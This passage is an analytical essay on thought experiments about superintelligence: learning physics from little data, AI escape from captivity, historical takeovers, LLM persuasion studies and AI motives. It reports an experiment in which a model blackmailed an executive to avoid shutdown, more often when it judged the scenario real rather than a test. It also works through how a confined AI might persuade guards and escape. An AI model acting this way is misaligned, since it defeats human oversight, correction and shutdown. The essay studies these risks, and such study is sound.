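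The whole plan takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, a speed ratio of about sixty billion to one, which is six thousand times Critch's ratio. The ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for the senders, so to them the frames are part of an ordinary film.

Yudkowsky changes several variables at once. The people are more talented than we are, almost all of them work on the problem, and they have years to study each frame, so it is hard to separate the effect of talent from the effect of the amount of work.

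The story also contains no actual frames to decode, so readers have to take Yudkowsky's word that the frames held enough information to work out the physics. In a similar challenge with real data, someone posted a file in no standard format on the website where the story appeared, and at least one reader worked out what was in it. But another human had made that file, which narrowed the possibilities a great deal.

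Even the story's humans don't work out everything. By the fifth frame they have a good account of how the objects in view move, but their equations seem too incomplete to make a universe, and millennia later they still don't fully know the physics of the other world.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky drew the much bolder conclusion that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It might still think Newton's theory more likely, but it would be directly considering Einstein's. He added that the first frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

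It takes at least three frames to see acceleration, because two give a speed and the third shows whether it has changed. The rest of the claim relies on mathematics. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. Yudkowsky thinks a civilisation like the one in the story would invent such tools even if it had seen nothing that required them, and would then have general relativity within reach when the apple appeared.

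Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data can teach only so much, but he thinks the limit is far higher than people assume. By his account, one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that each of your remaining hypotheses makes a definite prediction about the next bit. The ones that predict a 1 hold a share *p* of your belief. If a 1 arrives, which you expect with probability *p*, you drop the other hypotheses, with their share of 1 − *p*. If a 0 arrives, you drop the share *p*. On average you expect to remove

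*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. If you are already 99% sure that the next bit is a 1, you expect to remove only about 2%. A 0 would remove 99%, but you expect a 0 only once in a hundred times. You therefore learn very little from predictable bits, and a message full of repetition contains less information than its length suggests.

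Ten perfectly informative bits can single out one possibility among 1,024. One frame from the story could in principle single out one possibility among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits.

### Solomonoff induction

A reasoner also needs to know how much to believe each hypothesis before any data arrive. Yudkowsky's standard for this is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data. A program *ℓ* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the method favours simple explanations.

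The reasoner then compares the programs with what it has seen:

weight of the data *x* = the sum of 2^−*ℓ*(*p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

It throws out every program whose output disagrees with the data, and it predicts the next bit from the weights of those that remain.

Nobody can carry this out in full. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which will ever print another bit. Even listing the programs up to 1,000 bits long is infeasible, because there are about 10³⁰¹ of them and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky uses the method as a theoretical limit. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

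Suppose two theories fit the apple frames equally well, but one takes 1,000 more bits to write down. The odds of the longer theory relative to the shorter one are 2^−1000, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The ideal reasoner would never act on odds this low. It considers the longer theory only because it considers every theory that a computer can run, and it was already doing so before it saw any frames.

A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, about as much as a long sentence. If the longer theory correctly predicted a thousand bits that looked like coin tosses under the shorter one, the two would be equally probable. So a small amount of evidence could make up for general relativity's extra length, but only if the theories make different predictions about that evidence. Yudkowsky makes the same qualification when he notes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

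### What an apple leaves out

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the frames contain no such evidence. titotal addressed a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, in which Newton's theory is near the top of the list of candidate theories after three frames, and general relativity is fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal strengthened the claim because a theory on a list is of little use unless someone can achieve something with it. This seems right if the story is meant to tell us about power, because a mind that gives the true theory a probability of 2^−1000 can't do anything with it.

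titotal agrees that the first few frames teach a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch shifts more than its edges, and markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this a clever observer could infer a solid object in three dimensions. But once twenty frames have shown the apple falling at a constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Raw data are no help either if they are the wrong data. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room records hardly more than a toy one.

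The next problem is isolating the effect. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples side by side should drift together. For apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart:

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

acceleration = force / mass ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but the correction doesn't rescue the webcam. With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and they would take about 30 hours to meet. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is several hundred thousand times too small to shift the apple by one pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the attraction.

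A webcam would show two apples falling side by side at the same rate without moving towards each other. To somebody who has never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a balance that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

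Other explanations also fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. The frames can't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall near the Earth's surface.

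Another of titotal's rival explanations is that the camera sits in an accelerating spaceship. This is less of an obstacle to working out general relativity than it looks, since Einstein began from nearly the same comparison. He imagined someone in a closed lift who couldn't tell gravity from steady acceleration. So a falling apple contains a clue to the theory, but Einstein also had special relativity, and he wanted to replace Newton's idea that gravity acts at a distance.

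Physicists chose between Einstein's theory and Newton's by observing things much further away than a falling apple. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers needed a solar eclipse to photograph the effect. The apple video contains evidence of neither effect unless its background happens to include the right astronomical data.

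titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, asked them to look for a route to general relativity, and later revealed that both came from computer graphics. The software used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that inferred general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Short laws and long scenes

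Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a real photograph contains much more than a falling object. Shadows show where the light comes from, drops of water on the apple bend light, and the way grass springs back reveals something about materials. Some readers proposed working out relativity from light, by way of the laws of electromagnetism, without using gravity. But an ordinary camera records only three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, which aren't enough to reconstruct a full spectrum. titotal thought that an image from a spectrograph, which records the full spectrum, might at least give a clever observer the idea that light comes in packets.

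Another answer was that the laws of physics are short. One reader guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images supply megabytes of data. Another thought it might be about as simple as Newton's theory, since Einstein's main equation fits on one line for anyone who already knows the mathematics of curved space. titotal replied that the equation is long when written out in full. titotal conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but an observer with three pictures doesn't have that knowledge.

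The size of this gap matters a great deal. If general relativity takes only ten more bits than Newton's theory, its odds are about 1 in 1,000, and a careful reasoner would keep it in mind. If it takes 1,000 more bits, its odds are negligible. Nobody in the exchange calculated the gap, and the reader who argued that the two theories might be equally simple chose not to defend the claim about three frames.

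Another difficulty is that a program needs more than short laws to produce the frames. It must also describe the camera, the light, the apple and where all of them are. The reader who thought the laws would fit in a kilobyte allowed about a megabyte, or eight million bits, for the rules that connect them to the picture. Newton's theory and Einstein's need nearly the same description of the scene, so its length cancels when we compare them with each other, but not when we compare them with a crude program that just stores coloured dots without modelling the apple.

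Suppose the crude program needs two million bits for each frame, while the physical description needs eight million bits in total, however many frames it produces. After three frames the crude program has used six million bits, so it is shorter and gets almost all the weight. After five frames it has used ten million, so the physical description gets almost all the weight instead. These numbers are made up, and real frames contain noise that both programs would have to store. But they show how a bad theory can get more weight than the correct description of a simple universe when there is too little data.

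The best real examples of learning a lot from a little come from astronomy. Astronomers find planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of the starlight, and tell what a star is made of from its spectrum. When one of titotal's readers offered astronomy as a model for superintelligence, titotal answered that astronomers can read those faint signals only because physicists had worked out the relevant laws in experiments on Earth.

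I think titotal is right about the three frames, but that this matters less for real AI than it may seem. titotal agrees, writing that no real system would face such tight limits and that an AI with the same information as physicists could work out the laws far faster than they did. Where the information is missing, even a fast AI has to wait for someone to make the observation.

### The Einstein test

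A real AI system usually starts with a vast amount of human writing, so Einstein's situation is a fairer test than the webcam. By 1911 physicists knew about Mercury's strange orbit, had the laws of electromagnetism and could read about Riemann's geometry. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

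*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes giving an AI the knowledge available before a known breakthrough, such as special relativity in 1905, and asking it to solve the problems that led to the discovery.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried this with a model called Machina Mirabilis, which he trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment with the lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its attempts failed, and it mostly imitated the style of old physics texts.

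Hla's models are small. One version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, according to its description. The standard version's training data include some text from after 1900, according to the same description.

Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is hard. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The team built a filter to remove anything written later, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal still got through to an earlier, smaller version. Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany got through to the 13-billion-parameter model. Such leaks can happen because an old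 document carries the wrong date, or because a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes.

These leaks make a success hard to trust, because the model may have read the answer. They don't excuse a failure, since a leak could only have helped. But old text also handicaps models, because people had to scan all of it from paper. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up raised this to 70%.

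A model with a 1930 cutoff can't take Hassabis's test, since general relativity was fifteen years old by then. Levine and colleagues want to find out whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Their early results are more modest. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, the model could write some very short programs. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the decoding function. The researchers think this suggests it understands inverse functions.

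### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A test with planets gets around the problem of leaks, because the model reads no human text at all. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, generated the orbits of planets in many imaginary solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted well, even for solar systems it had never seen. (张 dates this work to July 2026, but it came out a year earlier.)

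Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had also found the law behind the orbits. They trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned something like Newton's mechanics should have picked this up easily, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which part of the data they used. They conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb.

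The same pattern appeared with the board game Othello. The models tended to treat two positions as alike when both allowed the same next moves, even if the boards were different.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that looks for the reason, puts the orbital model at about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and its largest training set at 20 billion tokens. Even at one bit per token, that is nearly 700 times as much data as the first seven frames in Yudkowsky's story. The orbits obeyed one short law exactly, so an ideal reasoner would have found it from a tiny fraction of the data. This supports Yudkowsky's view that existing learners are nowhere near the theoretical limit, and it also shows that a system can do its job almost perfectly without getting any closer to that limit.

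But the orbital model's only task was to predict the next position, not to look for a law. The people in the story spend decades inventing and discarding theories. An AI that reasons before answering can do some of that, so we can't infer from the orbital model's failure how well such an AI would do.

### Can language models jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect even much larger models to fail. The paper starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, in which a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience.

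Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction is finding a general rule in many examples, deduction is working out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which is the jump, is inventing an explanation for something surprising. He thinks that large language models (LLMs) have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents them from making the jump. In his view, Einstein made the jump by imagining physical situations, so an AI would need a physically realistic model of the world to do the same.

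He supports this with the history of relativity. Newton's theory worked very well. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had explained it by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, orbited near the Sun. Zahavy argues that with so little contrary data, Einstein couldn't have found his theory by looking for patterns.

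This history partly supports Yudkowsky too. If Einstein could reach general relativity when there was little in the data to suggest it, then a mind that is very good at inventing hypotheses can go far beyond its evidence. The two writers disagree about how it does so. Zahavy rejects the idea that discovery is a search for the shortest program that explains the observations, which is close to what Solomonoff induction does. But Solomonoff induction can give a theory substantial weight without much data, because short programs start with a high weight. Nobody can search through all the programs, though, and Zahavy's "jump" might be a name for whatever lets people search well.

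Other researchers doubt that the jump requires a body or a simulated one. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who introduced the idea that energy comes in packets. He had a formula that matched measurements of radiation from hot objects, and he kept asking why it worked. His reasoning did not depend on having felt anything. The paper also cites a suggestion that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a system could do with symbols alone.

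*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the dispute experimentally. It breaks the jump into four steps and tests the first two, using problems where the usual answer violates the stated conditions and only one other structure fits. Several models gave up the usual answer and found the right one. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should meet. The experiment doesn't show whether models can do that.

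### What small historical models say about large ones

The models that failed the Einstein test are far weaker than the best current systems. When Levine and colleagues announced their model in April 2026, they were still planning one at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for something like the original ChatGPT of 2022, but a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Unless training methods improve a lot, nobody can build a historical model as capable as a current one, so failures on this test are weak evidence about what the strongest systems could do. A clean success by a small model would be much stronger evidence, because a larger one could presumably do at least as well.

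The test won't work on the strongest models, because their training data includes writing about Einstein. They do very well on ordinary physics questions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on six widely used physics tests and found a real physics error in only 12. After they fixed the faulty questions, some scores rose as high as 94%. But exam questions mostly require deduction from known laws, and Zahavy already grants that models can do that.

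There is also some evidence that AI can find new ideas. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still disputed, since systems such as Co-Scientist have proposed hypotheses and laboratory work has confirmed some of their predictions. Mullainathan, who doubts that current models can infer general laws from sparse data, told reporters that an AI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős was real conceptual progress, though it combined ideas already in the literature. A confirmed hypothesis can still be a modest extension of existing knowledge, so these cases are stronger evidence against the claim that AI never has new ideas than against Zahavy's claim about new axioms.

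To test the strongest models on discovery, researchers have to give them something they haven't read. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms that would identify them, but a model might still recognise a famous idea. ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, avoids this by using virtual worlds whose physics, chemistry and biology follow completely different rules from ours. Its test system, Albert, explores these worlds with instruments. Unlike the humans under the flickering stars or the mind behind the webcam, Albert can choose what to measure next.

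## Imagining yourself among children: power over others, and what you would want

Working out the laws of nature wouldn't give a superintelligence power over people, who can refuse its requests, lock doors and switch off computers. The best-known thought experiments about gaining that power make everyone else less able instead of giving the reader a faster or better mind.

### Locked up by kindergartners

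The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gives a version in *Life 3.0* to explain why Prometheus, a superintelligent AI, would probably try to escape from the Omegas, the team that owns and confines it. He asks you to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish.

The children are afraid you will escape, so they veto anything that looks risky. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, so you have to give them instructions, which you can't write down until you have taught them to read. They won't bring power tools to your cell because they don't understand the tools well enough to know whether you could use them to escape. Tegmark bets that you would try to break out even if you wanted the children to flourish, because you could help them better from outside.

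Tegmark also thinks you would succeed in escaping. The cell may be badly built, especially if five-year-olds built it. You might persuade a guard that letting you out would be better for everyone. Or you could ask for a fishing rod to teach the children to fish, and use it to lift the keys from a sleeping guard. The children haven't prepared for these methods because they haven't thought of them, and Tegmark expects a superintelligence to likewise find methods we haven't thought of.

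Tegmark uses the story to make one claim about what Prometheus could do and another about what it would want. He warns readers not to assume that it would feel like an unfairly enslaved god. He gives it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible, and it would escape because its owners slow it down. He also doesn't expect it to be loyal to them for choosing its goal. In the same way, many people understand that our genes gave us a desire for sex because it spreads genes, and they use birth control anyway.

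Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told a shorter version in Las Vegas in August 2025. He compared people trying to control a smarter AI to a playground of three-year-olds with an adult working for them, according to MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025). Egan reports for CNN that he also warned that AI might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

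The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead uses an analogy from evolution, which he calls the "gorilla problem". According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line about 10 million years ago. Humans were physically weaker, but their bigger brains let them dominate the world, and gorillas ended up on the margins. The analogy is imperfect because gorillas never designed humans, tested them or decided whether to let them out.

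### Changing the adult and the children

If the jailers are fifteen years old instead of five, escape looks much less certain. If they are adults, this is an ordinary prison, and plenty of prisoners are cleverer than their guards. The intuition that the prisoner would escape therefore depends on a gap in ability about as wide as the one between an adult and a small child. The story assumes this gap, so it can't be evidence that a machine would be that far ahead of us.

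The adult also knows how farming, reading and locks work, because they grew up in the world that the disease destroyed. Someone with an adult's brain who had grown up alone in the cell might not know what a fishing rod was for. An AI trained on human writing would also know a lot, but people would have that knowledge too. The comparison would be closer if the children had a library and some of them could read.

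Having a body matters less. Suppose you can only talk to the children through a closed door. You can no longer force your way out or reach the keys with a fishing rod, but you can still try to persuade a guard to let you out. With five-year-olds that would probably be enough, since you only need one of them to open the door once.

Escaping would be harder if the children didn't trust you. Small children are used to doing what adults tell them, and they rely on them for food and comfort. Tegmark's children are already afraid of an escape, and we could add rules that nobody visits the cell alone and that someone records every conversation. Tegmark considers similar precautions for the Omegas, but thinks an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might win over a whole group.

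Unlike the children, AI developers can make copies of the AI, put each copy in a fake cell with the door ajar, and see what it does. They can also go back to an earlier version. If the children could do this to you, you wouldn't know whether the guard was really asleep, or whether you had tried the same trick yesterday and failed. To escape, you would have to behave well in every test and then act at the first real opportunity, which would be very difficult unless you could tell the two apart.

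The story also gives the children only one chance, because once you are out they can't put you back. The economist Robin Hanson criticised a similar assumption in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of Tegmark's book on Overcoming Bias. Tegmark treats future AI as a huge outlier among technologies, one that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong, and Hanson suggests this view needed a much more detailed argument.

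### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few people have sometimes taken power over many. Daniel Kokotajlo, who notes that he isn't a historian, collected three historical cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

| Commander | Own force | Opponent | Local allies | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 in the final assault | The Aztec empire, several million people | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault | During the war |
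| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Some Inca generals, among others | Before and during the conquest |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Yes | Not a factor |

Better weapons helped Cortés, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving, and doesn't think they would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of Cortés's success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests.

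Without his allies, Cortés would almost certainly have lost. Spaniards made up only about 1% of his side in the final assault on the Aztec capital, and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Winning those allies took skill, but they resented Aztec rule before he arrived. An AI might find allies in a similar way. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

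The role of disease is more disputed. In the comments, Matthew Barnett argued that it was the main cause of both American conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war, and Barnett quoted an estimate that it killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that losing 90% of its people makes a society ten times weaker. By that reasoning, if a small force could take over a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease, it could still take over one 1,000 times its size without it.

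Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo answered that the early death toll was probably nearer half, and that Cortés had held the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox reached the city. Kokotajlo had added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He also kept to his original view in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

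Afonso is Kokotajlo's best example because he had no help from plague or civil war, but he took ports, not whole empires. Kokotajlo also argues that he hasn't simply picked the winners, because the conquerors had few failures. One of the failures was Pánfilo de Narváez, who lost a battle to Cortés in 1520 and led another expedition into Florida in 1528. Of the about 300 men who marched inland, only four reached Mexico.

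These conquests show that a small group can sometimes take over a large society without anything like an adult's advantage over a child, so an AI might not need that advantage either. But they don't show what greater intelligence can do, because the conquerors weren't a more intelligent kind of being than the people they conquered. Weapons, experience and other people's quarrels may matter more than intelligence.

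### Cats, emus and elephants

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that being cleverer often gives you little control. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), he imagined Stephen Hawking, a brilliant physicist who could hardly move, trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat didn't want to go in, Hawking could do nothing about it. An AI on a server would also have no body at first and would have to talk people into helping. Cegłowski then replaced Hawking with Einstein, who was strong enough to grab the cat. But that strength has nothing to do with intelligence, and Einstein might still fail to get the cat into the carrier.

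MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), by Matthew Gray, answers that an internet connection is enough. Someone who has only a connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, and an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone to put it there. People are also easier to influence than cats because they understand language, so an AI can persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. This is a good answer to the point about bodies, but language also helps people resist, because unlike cats they can warn one another about a suspicious offer or agree on a rule against accepting it.

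Cegłowski's other example is the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The army sent just two guns and 10,000 rounds against about 20,000 birds. The emus split into small groups and ran, and the commander claimed 986 confirmed kills, about one for every ten rounds.

Gray replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu example supports this. The emus won against a poor method but lost heavily when the government went back to paying bounties, 57,034 of them in six months of 1934. The example mostly shows that the cleverer side may need several attempts, which matters a great deal if the other side can switch it off after the first.

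Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more general objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The growth in brain size that made humans dominant was small compared with the growth that came before it, which had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse. He also accused Bostrom of treating great intelligence as near-omnipotence, enough to outwit eight billion people who don't want to be enslaved.

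In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger replies that winning doesn't require omnipotence, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite obvious limits on human power. He also thinks the gap between AI and humans would be much bigger than the one between elephants and mice, because electronic hardware is so much faster than a brain, but he accepts that bottlenecks such as building a particle accelerator could still hold an AI back.

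Intelligence has given humans power over other animals, but mostly through tools and organisation that took many generations to develop. A newly built AI could use existing tools if people gave it access or it could persuade them to.

### How persuasive are language models?

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 language models could change people's minds by having them discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and moved those who initially disagreed by about 26 points. About 40% of the effect in the main comparison remained a month later.

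Tailoring the argument to the individual added little to the models' persuasiveness, less than one point on average. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%, mostly because they led the models to make more factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Persuading people is harder in real elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. Among 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

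Other experiments compared models with people. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 participants in which persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards a chosen answer, right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 68% of the time, and humans, who were paid extra for succeeding, about 60%. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes online debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and other personal details, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. Without those details, it did about as well as a human.

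These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but much smaller than the effect an adult with a bag of sweets can have on a three-year-old. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may well do better. But people risk nothing by changing a survey answer, while a guard who opens a door may lose their job.

Averages can also mislead, because a prisoner only has to persuade the weakest guard. Suppose an AI could talk 1 guard in 100 into letting it out, and it talks to 200 guards. The chance that at least one gives in is

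1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If two guards have to agree, and each decides independently, the chance that a given pair agrees is 1 in 10,000. With the same 200 guards in 100 pairs, the chance that at least one pair agrees is about 1%. So this rule, which a child could understand, would help a lot, unless the AI can get guards to persuade each other.

### From "could" to "would"

Hinton's own solution shows that a gap in ability doesn't determine what happens. He expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and gain control, and according to Fortune he thinks people need to give AI a "maternal instinct". A mother is far more capable than her baby, but she uses her abilities to look after it. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, made a related proposal that hard-coded goals could do for AI what instincts, such as the evolved instinct to care for young, do for animals, according to The Decoder.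 Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that people need governance and accountability from AI, not a dated view of motherhood.

An adult may use the same advantage in ability to bribe a small child or to look after it, depending on what the adult wants. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the name "giant cheesecake fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it may not want to, so it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. Optimists make this mistake when they conclude that AI will cure diseases because it could, as do pessimists who conclude that it will wipe us out because it could.

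First-person stories make this mistake easy to make without noticing. When you imagine being in the cell, you bring your own wishes. You resent your captivity, but you may also care about the children, and you would probably never consider killing them to use the building for something else. A machine might have neither feeling, so the story can make it seem angrier and kinder than it would be.

Davis thought it would be fairly easy to make an AI kind. He reasoned that an AI needs to understand what people consider moral in order to manipulate them well, and he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bensinger answered that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand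 a stranger's motives without sharing them.

Attributing human motives to language models isn't always a mistake, because the models learn from what people write. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other options, but a reader who imagined being trapped might have predicted this response. In a separate version, the model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test.

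### Unlimited power and good intentions

Another way to deal with motive is to state it openly and see what follows. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Not Taking Over the World* asks readers what they would do with unlimited power. They have no jailers left to outwit, so the answer depends only on what they want, not on their ability.

Many people would presumably want to cure diseases and then leave others to run their own lives. But they would still have to make choices, such as whether to stop wars or prevent someone else from gaining the same power. The exercise helps you find out what you value and which limits you would accept. You can't use it to tell whether an AI would accept those limits, because the restraint comes from you.

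Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, did almost the opposite in a 2020 series called *If I were a well-intentioned AI*. He imagines being an AI that wants to do what its designers intended but has only limited information about what that was. He starts with an image classifier and goes on to systems that act in the world.

An image-recognition network's mistake shows why this could help. When Google engineers had the network draw dumbbells in 2015, it drew them with muscular arms attached, presumably because its training pictures often showed someone lifting them. A well-intentioned network might notice that its pictures could mean either "dumbbell" or "dumbbell with an arm" and ask which one its designers wanted, but ordinary training gives it no reason to ask.

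Yudkowsky's reader has all the power and has to work out what to want, whereas Armstrong's AI already has good intentions and has to work out what they require. Armstrong's version is more useful for studying AI because it separates failures caused by bad motives from those that would happen even with good ones. Better motives won't fix a mistake that even a well-intentioned AI would make. When a well-intentioned AI would get something right, designers can try to build in the habits that helped, such as asking when the instructions are ambiguous. Armstrong avoids the cheesecake fallacy because he presents good intentions as an assumption and draws no conclusion about what real AI systems will want.

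The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a stranger motive in a story where humans are devoted to ants. The narrator runs to spear an anteater, caring much more about killing it than about his own safety, and feels deeply satisfied afterwards. Later the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, and the humans don't know what to do, or whether to do anything. They are far more capable than the ants and completely loyal to them, but that isn't enough for them to know how to deal with a problem nobody foresaw.

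### Why different goals may need the same things

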